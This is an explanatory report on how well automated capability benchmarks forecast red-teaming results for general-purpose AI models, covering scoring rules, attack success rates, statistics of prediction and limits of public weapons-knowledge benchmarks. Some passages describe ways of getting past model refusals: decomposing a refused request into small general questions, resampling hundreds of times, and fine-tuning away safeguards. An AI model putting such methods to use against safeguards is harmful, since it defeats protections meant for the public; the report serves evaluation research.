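# How well cheap capability benchmarks predict red-teaming outcomes for general-purpose AI models

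## Benchmarks, red teams and what each one measures

Companies that build large artificial intelligence (AI) models test them before release, partly to learn whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Some of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules that a program runs automatically and at low cost. The rest is red-teaming, in which people or programs adapt to the model as they search for dangerous abilities or failures. A company can run benchmarks every week, but red-teaming by human experts can take weeks, and the company pays for it by the hour.

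When a developer finishes a new version of a model, it gets benchmark scores within a day or so. It must then decide whether to commission weeks of expert testing or rely on what experts found in the previous version. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to red-team early versions and then the final one, because further training can introduce new abilities or weaknesses. A developer that follows this advice pays for expert testing several times per model. If benchmark scores predicted the experts' findings, the developer could reserve expert testing for the versions that need it, but relying on scores that only seem predictive could lead it to skip an important test.

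### What a general-purpose model is

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or ranks search results. Developers first pre-train a model on an immense quantity of text, images or other data, from which it learns broad information. They then refine it in post-training with further examples and rewards, which teach it to refuse certain requests. Finally, they combine the model with other components to make a usable system. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and other parts. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers, so a tester may get a different result from attacking the whole system than from testing the model alone.

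### From a question to a benchmark score

The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 200 questions on routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model must pick out all the correct ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run of the test on Beam, the company's first model, and on 12 other models. All 13 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the learned numbers that determine their behaviour.

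Take an invented item in the same format. A flask of cells has stopped growing, and the question lists six statements about the cause, three of them true. A program sends the text to the model once, without tools or worked examples, and with an instruction to finish with the letters of the correct statements. When the model replies, the program reads off the letters and compares them with the answer key. An exact match scores 1. Three true statements and one false one score 0, because the rule gives no partial credit. Over the whole test,

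accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

where N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the correct set of statements for question i, Ŝᵢ is the set the model chose, and the bracket counts 1 if the two are equal and 0 if they are not. Six statements allow 64 different selections, so a blind guess succeeds about 1.6% of the time, against 25% on an ordinary four-option question. Reflection AI ran the test three times on each model. Beam got 48.5% of its 600 attempts right, which put it eighth of the 13. SecureBio puts the median expert biologist, answering questions from his or her own field, below 33%.

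Once the experts have written the questions and the answer key, running the benchmark requires no further human judgement, so it is cheap and easy to repeat. Rigid scoring can also produce misleading results. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and the scoring program treated their answers as missing until the company removed the sign. Without that fix, those models' scores would have been too low.

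### From an attack to a red-team result

A red team has a goal but no fixed list of questions. Suppose a bicycle shop runs an assistant built on a general-purpose model and has instructed it to refer every question about brake repair to the staff. A tester tries to get full brake repair instructions from it. She asks outright, and the assistant declines. She says she works at the shop, and it declines again but offers to explain how brakes work in general. She accepts, breaks the job into small general questions, and has most of the procedure eight turns later. A grader then checks the transcript against a rubric listing the parts, the order of work, the settings and the final safety check.

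Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them, graded its attacks on Beam in much the same way, except that the attacker was a program. In its chemical tests, each rubric had 5 to 9 criteria worth 18 to 20 points in total. An attempt succeeded only if it earned more than 70% of the points, so vague or half-right answers did not count as successes.

Red teams usually summarise many such attempts with an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attack attempts that work or the share of targeted behaviours on which at least one attempt works. Gray Swan uses "attack success rate" for the share of attempts and "break rate" for the share of behaviours. The two can differ widely. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working and the attacker makes 100 independent attempts at every behaviour, the rate per attempt is 2%, while the rate per behaviour is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about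 87%.

Reflection AI reports that in Beam's tests for cyber offence and several other areas, single attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could still find a way through in most scenarios. In biology and chemistry, attacks also rarely succeeded, and they worked at least once in fewer than half of the scenarios. The rate per behaviour is the more relevant figure for a patient attacker, although it rises with the number of attempts the testers make.

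### Capability findings, safeguard findings and uplift

Barrett and colleagues want red teams to look for dangerous capabilities as well as vulnerabilities, and the two kinds of result need separate names. A capability finding is about what a model can do, or help someone do, when it is not refusing. If a mechanic describes 30 bicycle faults to the model and it diagnoses 27 correctly, that is a capability finding. A safeguard finding is about whether someone can break a model's refusals, filters or policies, as the tester did by talking the shop's assistant out of its brake rule.

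Uplift is a capability finding that measures how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with the model and H is their performance without it. If 12 of 20 beginners mend a gear with the model's help, and 6 of 20 do so with manuals and web search, U is 2. They also want results for the model working alone, to show whether the people added anything or merely passed on its output. When nobody succeeds without the model, H is zero and U has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning in itself, because the model lets people do something they could not do before.

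Most red-teaming does not produce this number. Vaccaro and colleagues object that the exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears and rarely include a baseline of what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. A red team can therefore show that a model gives an alarming answer without showing that the answer helps anyone.

### Why the findings can disagree

A model's knowledge comes largely from pre-training, while its refusals come from later training and the filters around it. A developer can change a model's refusals substantially without adding to its knowledge. During Beam's safety training, one stage raised its refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, and the next stage, which merged several specialised versions of the model, lowered refusal by 4.4%.

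A highly capable model with strong refusals will look dangerous in a capability test and safe in a safeguard test. A weak model that agrees to every request but gets the science wrong will get the reverse result, failing the safeguard test even though its answers are too inaccurate to help anyone.

Beam comes close to the first case. It scored 61% on SecureBio's test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of the 13 models, although the top five were within one percentage point of each other. It also declined 64.6% of the 398 high-risk biological requests in a separate SecureBio refusal benchmark, the second-highest rate of the 13. Ten of the other models declined 35.9% or fewer. Beam would therefore rank first for concern on its knowledge score alone but near the bottom on its refusal score.

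Reflection AI also ran a small trial with people. Twenty participants without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for a hazardous biological task. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero, so both medians were zero. The mean was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. The company acknowledges that the sample is too small for statistical significance, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. No group worked without a model, so the trial compares Beam with a model that people can already download and does not measure U as defined above. Participants may have scored zero because the model lacked the knowledge, because it refused, or because they could not use a good answer, and these causes can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

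The grading rule also affects what a test measures. Gray Swan's rubrics give points for correct and specific content, so a model that does not know the answer can appear well guarded. SecureBio's refusal benchmark counts any substantive reply, even a wrong one, as a failure to refuse, so it comes closer to measuring refusals alone. But it sends each request only once, in fixed wording, so it does not test how well safeguards hold against someone who keeps trying.

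The reassurance that strong refusals offer also depends on who holds the model. When a developer plans to release the weights, Barrett and colleagues recommend that red teams check whether the safeguards survive further training by people who download them. If further training removes the safeguards, only the capability finding still applies.

### What the two kinds of test cost

Prices for automated runs vary widely. At the low end, *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports the full costs of a harmless guessing game that six current models each played 68 times. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to evaluate models, covers more expensive benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Red-teaming can also be automated. *AgenticRed* (2026) describes a program that searches for better attack methods. The Beam report gives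 hours but no prices for human work.

| Test | Kind | Effort or price |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing game, 68 games per model (*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*) | Automated test | $16 to $121 and 3.6 to 25 hours per model |
| SWE-bench Verified (*The Price of Progress*) | Automated benchmark | Thousands of dollars for some models |
| One search for attack methods (*AgenticRed*) | Automated red-teaming | $500 to $1,000 over five days |
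| Outside testers on Beam (Reflection AI) | Red-teaming | 1,000 hours with the contractor Handshake, 500 with the contractor Mercor |
| In-house attacks on Beam (Reflection AI) | Human and automated red-teaming | More than 2,000 attempts over 96 hours |
| Trial with novices on Beam (Reflection AI) | Uplift-style trial | 20 people with five hours each, plus expert graders |

At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the 1,500 hours of outside testing would cost $150,000, more than a thousand times as much as the most expensive run of the guessing game. Halving or doubling the rate would not change the comparison much. The 1,500 hours were also not excessive. The testers covered 13 categories of harm, which leaves about 115 hours for each if they divided their time evenly, and they spread those hours over several versions of the model. Barrett and colleagues cite guidance from the AI company Anthropic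 that experts need to spend more than 100 hours with a model to understand its true capabilities in a single domain. Some of the money also went toward improving the model, since the company used the failures from earlier rounds in training.

The table shows that the costs of benchmarks and red-teaming overlap. An automated attack search can cost less than a long software benchmark, and *The Price of Progress* warns that benchmarks in which a model carries out long tasks are becoming too expensive for academic groups. The large gap, in both time and money, is between automated work and expert labour. Large trials with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, while new models appear week by week.

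Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that current benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but fall several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones.

### The two questions

A developer that wants to use the cheap tests to ration the costly ones needs an answer for each kind of finding:

1. Does a benchmark score forecast capability findings, meaning what experts and trials will show that the model can do or help someone do?
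2. Does a benchmark score forecast safeguard findings, meaning how well the model's refusals, filters and policies will hold against people and programs that try to break them?

Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting capability uplift with a regression of the form U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ, where each BM is a benchmark score and each β is how much the expected uplift changes with that score. Researchers would fit the regression to trials on older models and apply it to new ones. They would still run human trials as spot checks and on versions whose forecast crosses a preset limit. That limit would serve as a trigger, which is a score or event, fixed in advance, that requires a developer to start in-depth evaluation. Vaccaro and colleagues also report that existing uplift studies have samples that are too small, often lack control groups and use inconsistent methods, which leaves little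 usable data for fitting the regression.

There is less initial reason to expect benchmarks to predict what red teams will find about safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues note a consistent pattern of models excelling on standard benchmarks but still failing under attack. An attacker can also change methods after every refusal, while the benchmark's questions stay the same.

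## What it takes to show that a score predicts a finding

Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts a separate outcome that matters. A driving theory test has predictive validity if people who score well have fewer accidents later. For a benchmark, the outcome is what the red team later finds, and a developer needs evidence linking the two before relying on the regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose. That evidence is hard to collect because benchmark scores and red-team results can rise together for reasons that have little to do with the danger in question.

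### The study that would test it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chemistry benchmark predicts how much useful help expert chemists can get from a model. She chooses 20 models from several developers, including weak ones, then runs the benchmark on each and has a red team examine it. Both tests must use the same version of each model. The red team should not know the benchmark scores, because testers who expect a model to be dangerous may search harder. Practice may also make the models tested last look more dangerous, so the researcher should shuffle the order.

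Access and safeguards have to match too. Otherwise, as in the trial with novices on Beam, a poor result could reflect either a lack of knowledge or a refusal. For capability findings, the researcher turns refusals off in both tests. For safeguard findings, she leaves every filter on and gives the attackers the same time, tools and number of attempts on each model.

A researcher should write down her analysis plan before seeing any results. Zhu did this in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of a public leaderboard, with four hypotheses and a pass mark for each. One hypothesis required a statistic to fall by at least 15 points. It fell by 14.9, and Zhu reported a failure. Zhu could easily have called that result a success if the pass mark had not been fixed in advance.

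A correlation within the original 20 models describes only those 20. To test a forecast, the researcher has to fit her formula on older models and record a prediction for each new model before sending it to the red team.

### Reading a correlation

The usual summary of paired results is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is model i's benchmark score, yᵢ is its red-team result, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The value is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if there is no straight-line relation.

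Five invented models score 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 on a test of bicycle knowledge. Mechanics then find that the models can guide a beginner through 1, 2, 4, 10 and 40 out of 50 repairs, respectively. The benchmark puts the models in the right order, but Pearson's r is only 0.83 because the relation is a curve and a straight line fits it badly. The best-fitting line is furthest off for the strongest model, which a safety team would care about most. It predicts about 29 repairs, and the model manages 40.

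Rank correlation, also called Spearman's correlation, applies the same formula to the models' positions in the two rankings, and in this example it equals 1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses rank correlation in *benchmark correlations* because benchmark scores flatten out as models approach the maximum. But even a perfect rank correlation gives only the order, so the mechanics could not have learned from it that the last step up the ranking was worth 30 repairs.

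A correlation that sounds high can leave much uncertainty about any single model. If benchmark and red-team results are both measured in standard deviations from their averages, the best straight-line prediction of the red-team result is the correlation, r, times the benchmark score. Actual results vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), which is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 when r = 0.8. A model one standard deviation above average on the benchmark then has a predicted red-team result 0.8 standard deviations above average. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% range runs from about −0.4, which is slightly below average, to 2.0, which would be among the most worrying results.

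By the same arithmetic, a model with an exactly average benchmark score has about a 5% chance of a red-team result more than one standard deviation above average, against 16% for a model about which nothing is known. Knowing the benchmark score cuts the risk of such a result by about two thirds. Whether the remaining 5% is acceptable depends on the harm. Raising r to 0.9 would only narrow the spread of red-team results among models with the same score to 0.44 standard deviations.

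### Too few models, and models that are too alike

Expert red-teaming is expensive, so most studies that pair it with benchmarks will have few models. To see how much this matters, statisticians convert r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], whose error is close to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3) for n independent models. They add and subtract 1.96 of these standard deviations and convert the ends back to correlations. For an observed r of 0.7:

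| Independent models | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.80 to 0.99 |
| 7 | −0.11 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |

A correlation of r = 0.7 across seven models is compatible with no relation at all. With twenty models, the same correlation would rule that out, but the score could still be anything from a weak predictor to a very good one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that they typically report a single figure without a confidence interval to show this kind of uncertainty.

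The table is accurate only if the models are independent, and many are not. A developer may release a small, a medium and a large model that share training data and refusal training, and then update all three. If a quirk of that training makes one model do better on the benchmark than in expert red-teaming, the others probably share the quirk. In the extreme case where 20 models consist of four families of five near copies each, the chart shows 20 dots, but the evidence is closer to the first row of the table.

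Zhu's leaderboard study shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Its main sample had 96 configurations, some of which were the same model with different settings for how long it reasons before answering. When Zhu kept only one row per underlying model, leaving 89, the statistic that had missed its pass mark at 14.9 points rose to 24.1. A researcher can guard against the problem by leaving out one model family at a time, fitting the forecast on the others and testing it on the one left out.

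The correlation between two tests also depends on how widely the models differ in ability. Epoch AI points out that the time-horizon scores published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order, so correlations are high. Fiction.liveBench, a benchmark of long-text reading, covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in ability that different tests can rank them differently.

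The loss can be large. If r is 0.8 across all models and the frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, have only half the spread in benchmark scores, the expected correlation among them is

0.5 × 0.8 / √(1 − 0.8² + 0.5² × 0.8²) ≈ 0.55

even though the underlying relation has not changed. This assumes a straight-line relation with the same scatter everywhere. A company deciding whether its newest model is more dangerous than last season's is working inside that narrow range, so a correlation across six years of models will flatter the benchmark it relies on. Companies may also commission expert testing mainly for their strongest models, which would narrow the range further.

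### The general ability factor

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Within a category such as mathematics or coding, the median was 0.79, and across categories it was still 0.68. Researchers call the shared component of these scores the general ability factor.

A common way to extract a general ability score is principal component analysis. The researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescales each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A program then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, and its value for each model is that model's general ability score. The program can then find a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much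 of the remaining variation as possible.

The share of variation in the first component follows almost directly from the correlations. If every pair of k benchmarks has correlation r, the share is [1 + (k − 1)r]/k. Zhu's 12 benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.79. The formula gives 81% for that average, and the measured share was 79.4%. A dominant first component therefore adds nothing to the correlations as evidence that models have a single underlying ability.

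The share also depends on which models and benchmarks the table includes. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half for a varied set of recent benchmarks, where the analyst estimated many of the missing scores. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used factor analysis, a related method that covers only the variation the tests share. One factor accounted for 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

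The highest figure, 90%, comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which used 19 models and five benchmarks. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, and interprets it as evidence that the two skills are nearly independent. The analysis required at least five models for each pair of tests. If this pair had only five, the 95% interval would run from −0.87 to 0.89, which is too wide to show whether the two skills are related.

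The general factor complicates any claim that a particular benchmark predicts a particular danger, because the two can correlate simply by both depending on general ability. Suppose that a poetry quiz correlates at 0.9 with general ability and a chemistry red-team result correlates with it at 0.8. The quiz and the red-team result will then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even if poetry and chemistry have nothing else in common. If a chemistry benchmark also correlates with the red-team result at 0.72, that correlation doesn't show that its chemistry questions matter.

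For a developer who only wants a forecast, the poetry quiz would work quite well as long as new models kept improving at everything together. It would fail when a developer changed one ability on its own, for instance by removing hazardous biology from the training data or by training a model specially for laboratory work. A forecast would be most useful in those cases, so a good validity study needs to include such models.

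Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the size of that fall included zero. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concluded that the dominant factor on an older leaderboard of open models was largely a proxy for model size. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size in Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the agreement.

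Epoch AI offers two explanations for the factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark tables look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters considerably for predicting red-team findings, because in the contingent world a coding score would forecast dangerous chemistry capability only while developers kept investing in chemistry as well.

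Epoch AI's second component slightly supports the contingent view. It separates models that are good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with software tools, from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at one end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline statistically significant, and Epoch AI calls the evidence weak, but it suggests that the errors of a single-number forecast may cluster by developer, which is another reason not to count a company's models as independent.

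A new benchmark should therefore have to outperform predictors that are easier to obtain. For the red-team study, the researcher could compare four forecasts, based on release date alone, a general ability score alone, the chemistry benchmark alone, and both scores together. If adding the chemistry benchmark to the general score does not reduce the error, it has no predictive value beyond that score, however relevant its questions look.

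### Forecasting harder tasks from simple scores

Nobody has yet run that comparison at scale with expert red teams as the outcome, but several groups have tried to predict results on difficult automated tests from results on easier ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) extracted principal components from simple benchmark scores and fitted a curve from those components to scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agentic tasks. It fitted the curve on weaker models, then used it to predict the results of GPT-4 and Claude 2, which scored more than 10% higher than any model in the fit, and it reports that the predictions were accurate. This is encouraging because the curve extended beyond the models used to fit it, but with so few strong models tested, luck could explain much of the accuracy.

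Kearns objects that the components in this method largely track model size and fit the particular benchmarks too closely. An alternative statistical model in the same thesis, which treats size, ability and measurement error separately, predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, checked forecasts against time. They sorted 38 models by release date, fitted curves on the earlier ones and predicted the later ones on six ordinary benchmarks. The measure of error is the root mean squared error, roughly the typical size of a miss:

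| Predictor | Typical miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| First principal component of the other benchmarks | 6.8 |
| Chatbot Arena rating, from users' votes between pairs of answers | 8.0 |
| Computing power used in training | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

General ability scores clearly predicted better than release dates here. Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Arena ratings to forecast scores on agentic tests, though they had not checked the method in this way on those tests. For January 2026, they forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, with a simple scaffold (the prompts, tools and software through which a model works) and 87% with the best available one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on these tasks with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. That gap of 29 points comes from elicitation, the effort to bring out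 a model's best performance, and is about four times the typical error of the best predictor in the table. A forecast that doesn't specify the scaffold is therefore of limited use to a red team, whose job is to find the best one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the idea of a single ability score furthest. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which combines 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Each model m gets a capability C, each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

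score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because every model and every benchmark sits on the same scale, the method can compare two models that never took the same test.

Ho and colleagues used these capability numbers to predict METR's time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that a model's time horizon is how long a human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes. Ho and colleagues fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both numbers and tested it on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). The median was 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data for the same test. Some benchmarks did worse than guessing the average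 for every model. One of these was SWE-bench Verified, even though METR's tasks are also largely about software. So a narrow test whose subject is closer to the outcome is not necessarily the better predictor.

One mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, reached 97%. Ho and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because it had only about ten models in common with METR's data. They give the fitted relation as

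time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

in minutes, to judge by its values. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 gives 3.8 minutes, close to the figure above. But the exponential also magnifies small errors. A difference of 0.2 in capability, about the gap that separated the ten strongest models at the time, doubles the predicted horizon.

In a more recent test, Zhu used leaderboard data from July 2026 to predict scores on each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from the other 11 benchmarks. Release date and model size accounted for 46% of the variation in scores among models left out of the fit. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77%, with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. Splitting ability into three factors raised this to 81%, but the improvement disappeared with a different family of statistical methods. The 11 predictors always included the other three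 work benchmarks, which makes the task easier than predicting a new kind of test.

These results make it plausible that a score on a cheap general benchmark helps predict performance on harder tasks. They do not show that it predicts red-team findings, because the outcome in every case was another benchmark. Even METR's time horizon is an estimate from a fixed set of tasks.

### The red-team result as a measurement

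A red-team result can also be inaccurate. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumptions about the attacker and how the testers sampled their attempts. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even though the model stays the same.

The red-teaming procedure includes who is on the team. Chemists may notice a small error that ruins an answer, while security specialists may get around a filter in a way the chemists would not try. Tool access can matter as much for a red team as the scaffold did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

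The number of attempts affects the measured gap between two models. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time on model A and 2% of the time on model B, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is 10% for A and 18% for B after 10 attempts, 63% and 87% after 100, and above 98% for both after 400. A short exercise will therefore probably miss the weakness in both models, while a very long one will almost certainly find it in both and make them look equally weak.

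If the attackers break every model, the outcome does not vary, so its correlation with benchmark scores cannot be calculated. Kaur similarly argues that an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models gives a team no information about which kind it is testing.

Statisticians summarise random error of this sort as reliability, which is the correlation between two independent repeats of the same test on the same models. For a red team, that means giving two comparable teams the same models without letting them confer. If their results correlate at 0.6, the reliability is 0.6. A benchmark that runs in a fixed way might reach 0.9. Unreliability in either test pulls down the correlation between them:

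observed r = true r × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Suppose the true correlation between benchmark scores and models' real danger is 0.9. If the reliability is 0.9 for the benchmark and 0.6 for the red-teaming, the observed correlation will be about 0.9 × √(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.66. A reader might blame the benchmark for this drop, which comes mostly from the red-teaming's lower reliability. Averaging the results of two such red teams would raise the red-teaming reliability to 0.75 and the observed correlation to about 0.74.

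Running the formula backwards gives a higher, corrected figure, which is reasonable to use for judging whether the benchmark tracks the underlying danger. A developer who wants to predict next month's red-team result should use the uncorrected 0.66, because that result will contain just as much random error. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated. If the same AI model grades both and gives long answers higher scores, the shared bias can make the tests agree more than they should.

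### When attack success rates can be compared

Random error averages out over enough teams and attempts, but a difference in method does not. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study of attack success rates, sets two conditions for comparing them fairly. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. In the paper's medical example, comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one does not prove that the new drug is better.

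Red-teaming studies have compared attacks that were given different numbers of tries. Huang and co-authors reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an established rival on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rival got one response to each harmful request. The new attack got 392 by varying the settings that control how random the model's answers are, and a request counted as a success if the most promising response worked. With that many tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success per response would almost always succeed.

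Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 100 requests on two sizes of the model. With one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting. When they took the best of 49 responses, it rose as the answers became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it raised others from practically zero to a small chance, and repetition turned those small chances into successes. They also sent the smaller model plain harmful requests 50 times each, with no attack technique, and reached a success rate of 83%. The strongest of 17 published techniques had scored 88% on the same model, although under a different judge.

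A predictive validity study can go wrong in the same way if it combines red-team results from several companies' reports. One company may count successes on single attempts, while another counts behaviours broken after hundreds of attempts. The benchmark would then have to predict differences in the companies' testing methods as well as in the models' weaknesses.

The choice of requests can also make a success rate misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a study by Chu and co-authors. Only one would clearly break the relevant company policy if the model complied, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such a list mostly measures the model's willingness to answer ordinary questions. Comparisons between kinds of harm are also unreliable, because nobody has checked that the requests in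 one category are as hard to get past the safeguards as those in another.

Finally, the judge that decides whether an attack worked makes mistakes, and may make more on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and co-authors in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. Haiku looks safer under the first judge and Sonnet under the second, so whether a benchmark's ranking of the two models counts as correct depends on which judge is used.

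Chouldechova and colleagues express the problem as a formula. If the true success rate is α, the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures, then

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of attempts correctly on both. But the measured success rates are 46% on the first system and 60% on the second. This happens if the judge recognizes 76% of successes on the first system and counts 16% of failures as successes, while on the second those rates are 90% and 30%.

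They recommend that testers report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method. To measure that accuracy, a researcher can have experts regrade a sample of transcripts from every model. She can then calculate the true rate as (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), which gives 50% for both systems in the example.

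## Why chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge is hard to benchmark in public

To study how well a benchmark predicts red-teaming results, researchers need one whose questions are relevant to the danger the red team will look for. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the most relevant questions are often too dangerous to publish, and few people can write them. Developers therefore rely on substitute benchmarks, and how well these predict expert findings depends partly on what their makers had to leave out.

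### Five obstacles

If a benchmark's questions covered the hardest steps in making a weapon, its answer key would help someone who wanted to make one. Even without the key, the list of topics would point to the steps that matter. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public test they designed to avoid this problem. They avoided collecting sensitive information directly, because publishing it would make attackers more capable, and they say that an open benchmark cannot even list every area of biology with harmful uses. This hazard rules out a public benchmark of the most dangerous knowledge, but not a private one or a public one on related but safer knowledge.

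Secrecy laws restrict benchmarks more than export controls do. Governments classify some weapons knowledge, so a company whose staff have no security clearance cannot write questions about it or check the answers, even for a private test. Export controls restrict sending certain technical information abroad, so a benchmark's makers must remove some questions but can publish the rest.

Qualified question writers are scarce, which makes a benchmark smaller, more expensive and less accurate but doesn't prevent developers from building one. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, warns that developers may have no access to the expertise they need, partly because people with information about chemical and biological weapons may guard it closely. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000, or about $48 per question, on a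 set of 4,157 questions, of which 2,225 cover cyber offence, 1,520 biology and only 412 chemistry. For a model that gets half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points on the cyber set and 5 on the chemistry set. The smallest chemistry category has 15 questions and a margin of about 25 points, so its score is almost useless for judging whether a new model has improved.

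A language model can write some of the questions. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory but other people could answer only with the abstract. This is much cheaper than hiring biologists, but the questions can't test knowledge that experts have never written down.

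Much practical skill is never written down. A person can explain how to straighten a bicycle wheel and still ruin one. A written test can include troubleshooting questions, as parts of WMDP do, but it can't show whether someone would succeed in the lab. NIST points out that serious harm usually takes a chain of tasks, many of them physical, and that a model helps with only some of them. A fully realistic test could also be too dangerous or unethical to run. Li and colleagues discuss the objection that the real constraint is materials and equipment. They answer that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease this constraint, and that some knowledge helps people get around it. That is a fair reason to test knowledge, but it leaves the other steps unmeasured. Omitting those steps makes a benchmark less accurate, often by overstating the danger. NIST warns that cheap early benchmarks may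 suggest dangerous capabilities that more rigorous and realistic tests do not confirm.

Published questions can end up in later models' training data. Researchers call this contamination. It makes a benchmark less accurate over time, and in the worst case the score shows only that the model was trained on the answers. The sources of the questions can cause a similar problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many of their biology questions come from open-access papers that are probably in models' training data, so a model may recall an answer without understanding it.

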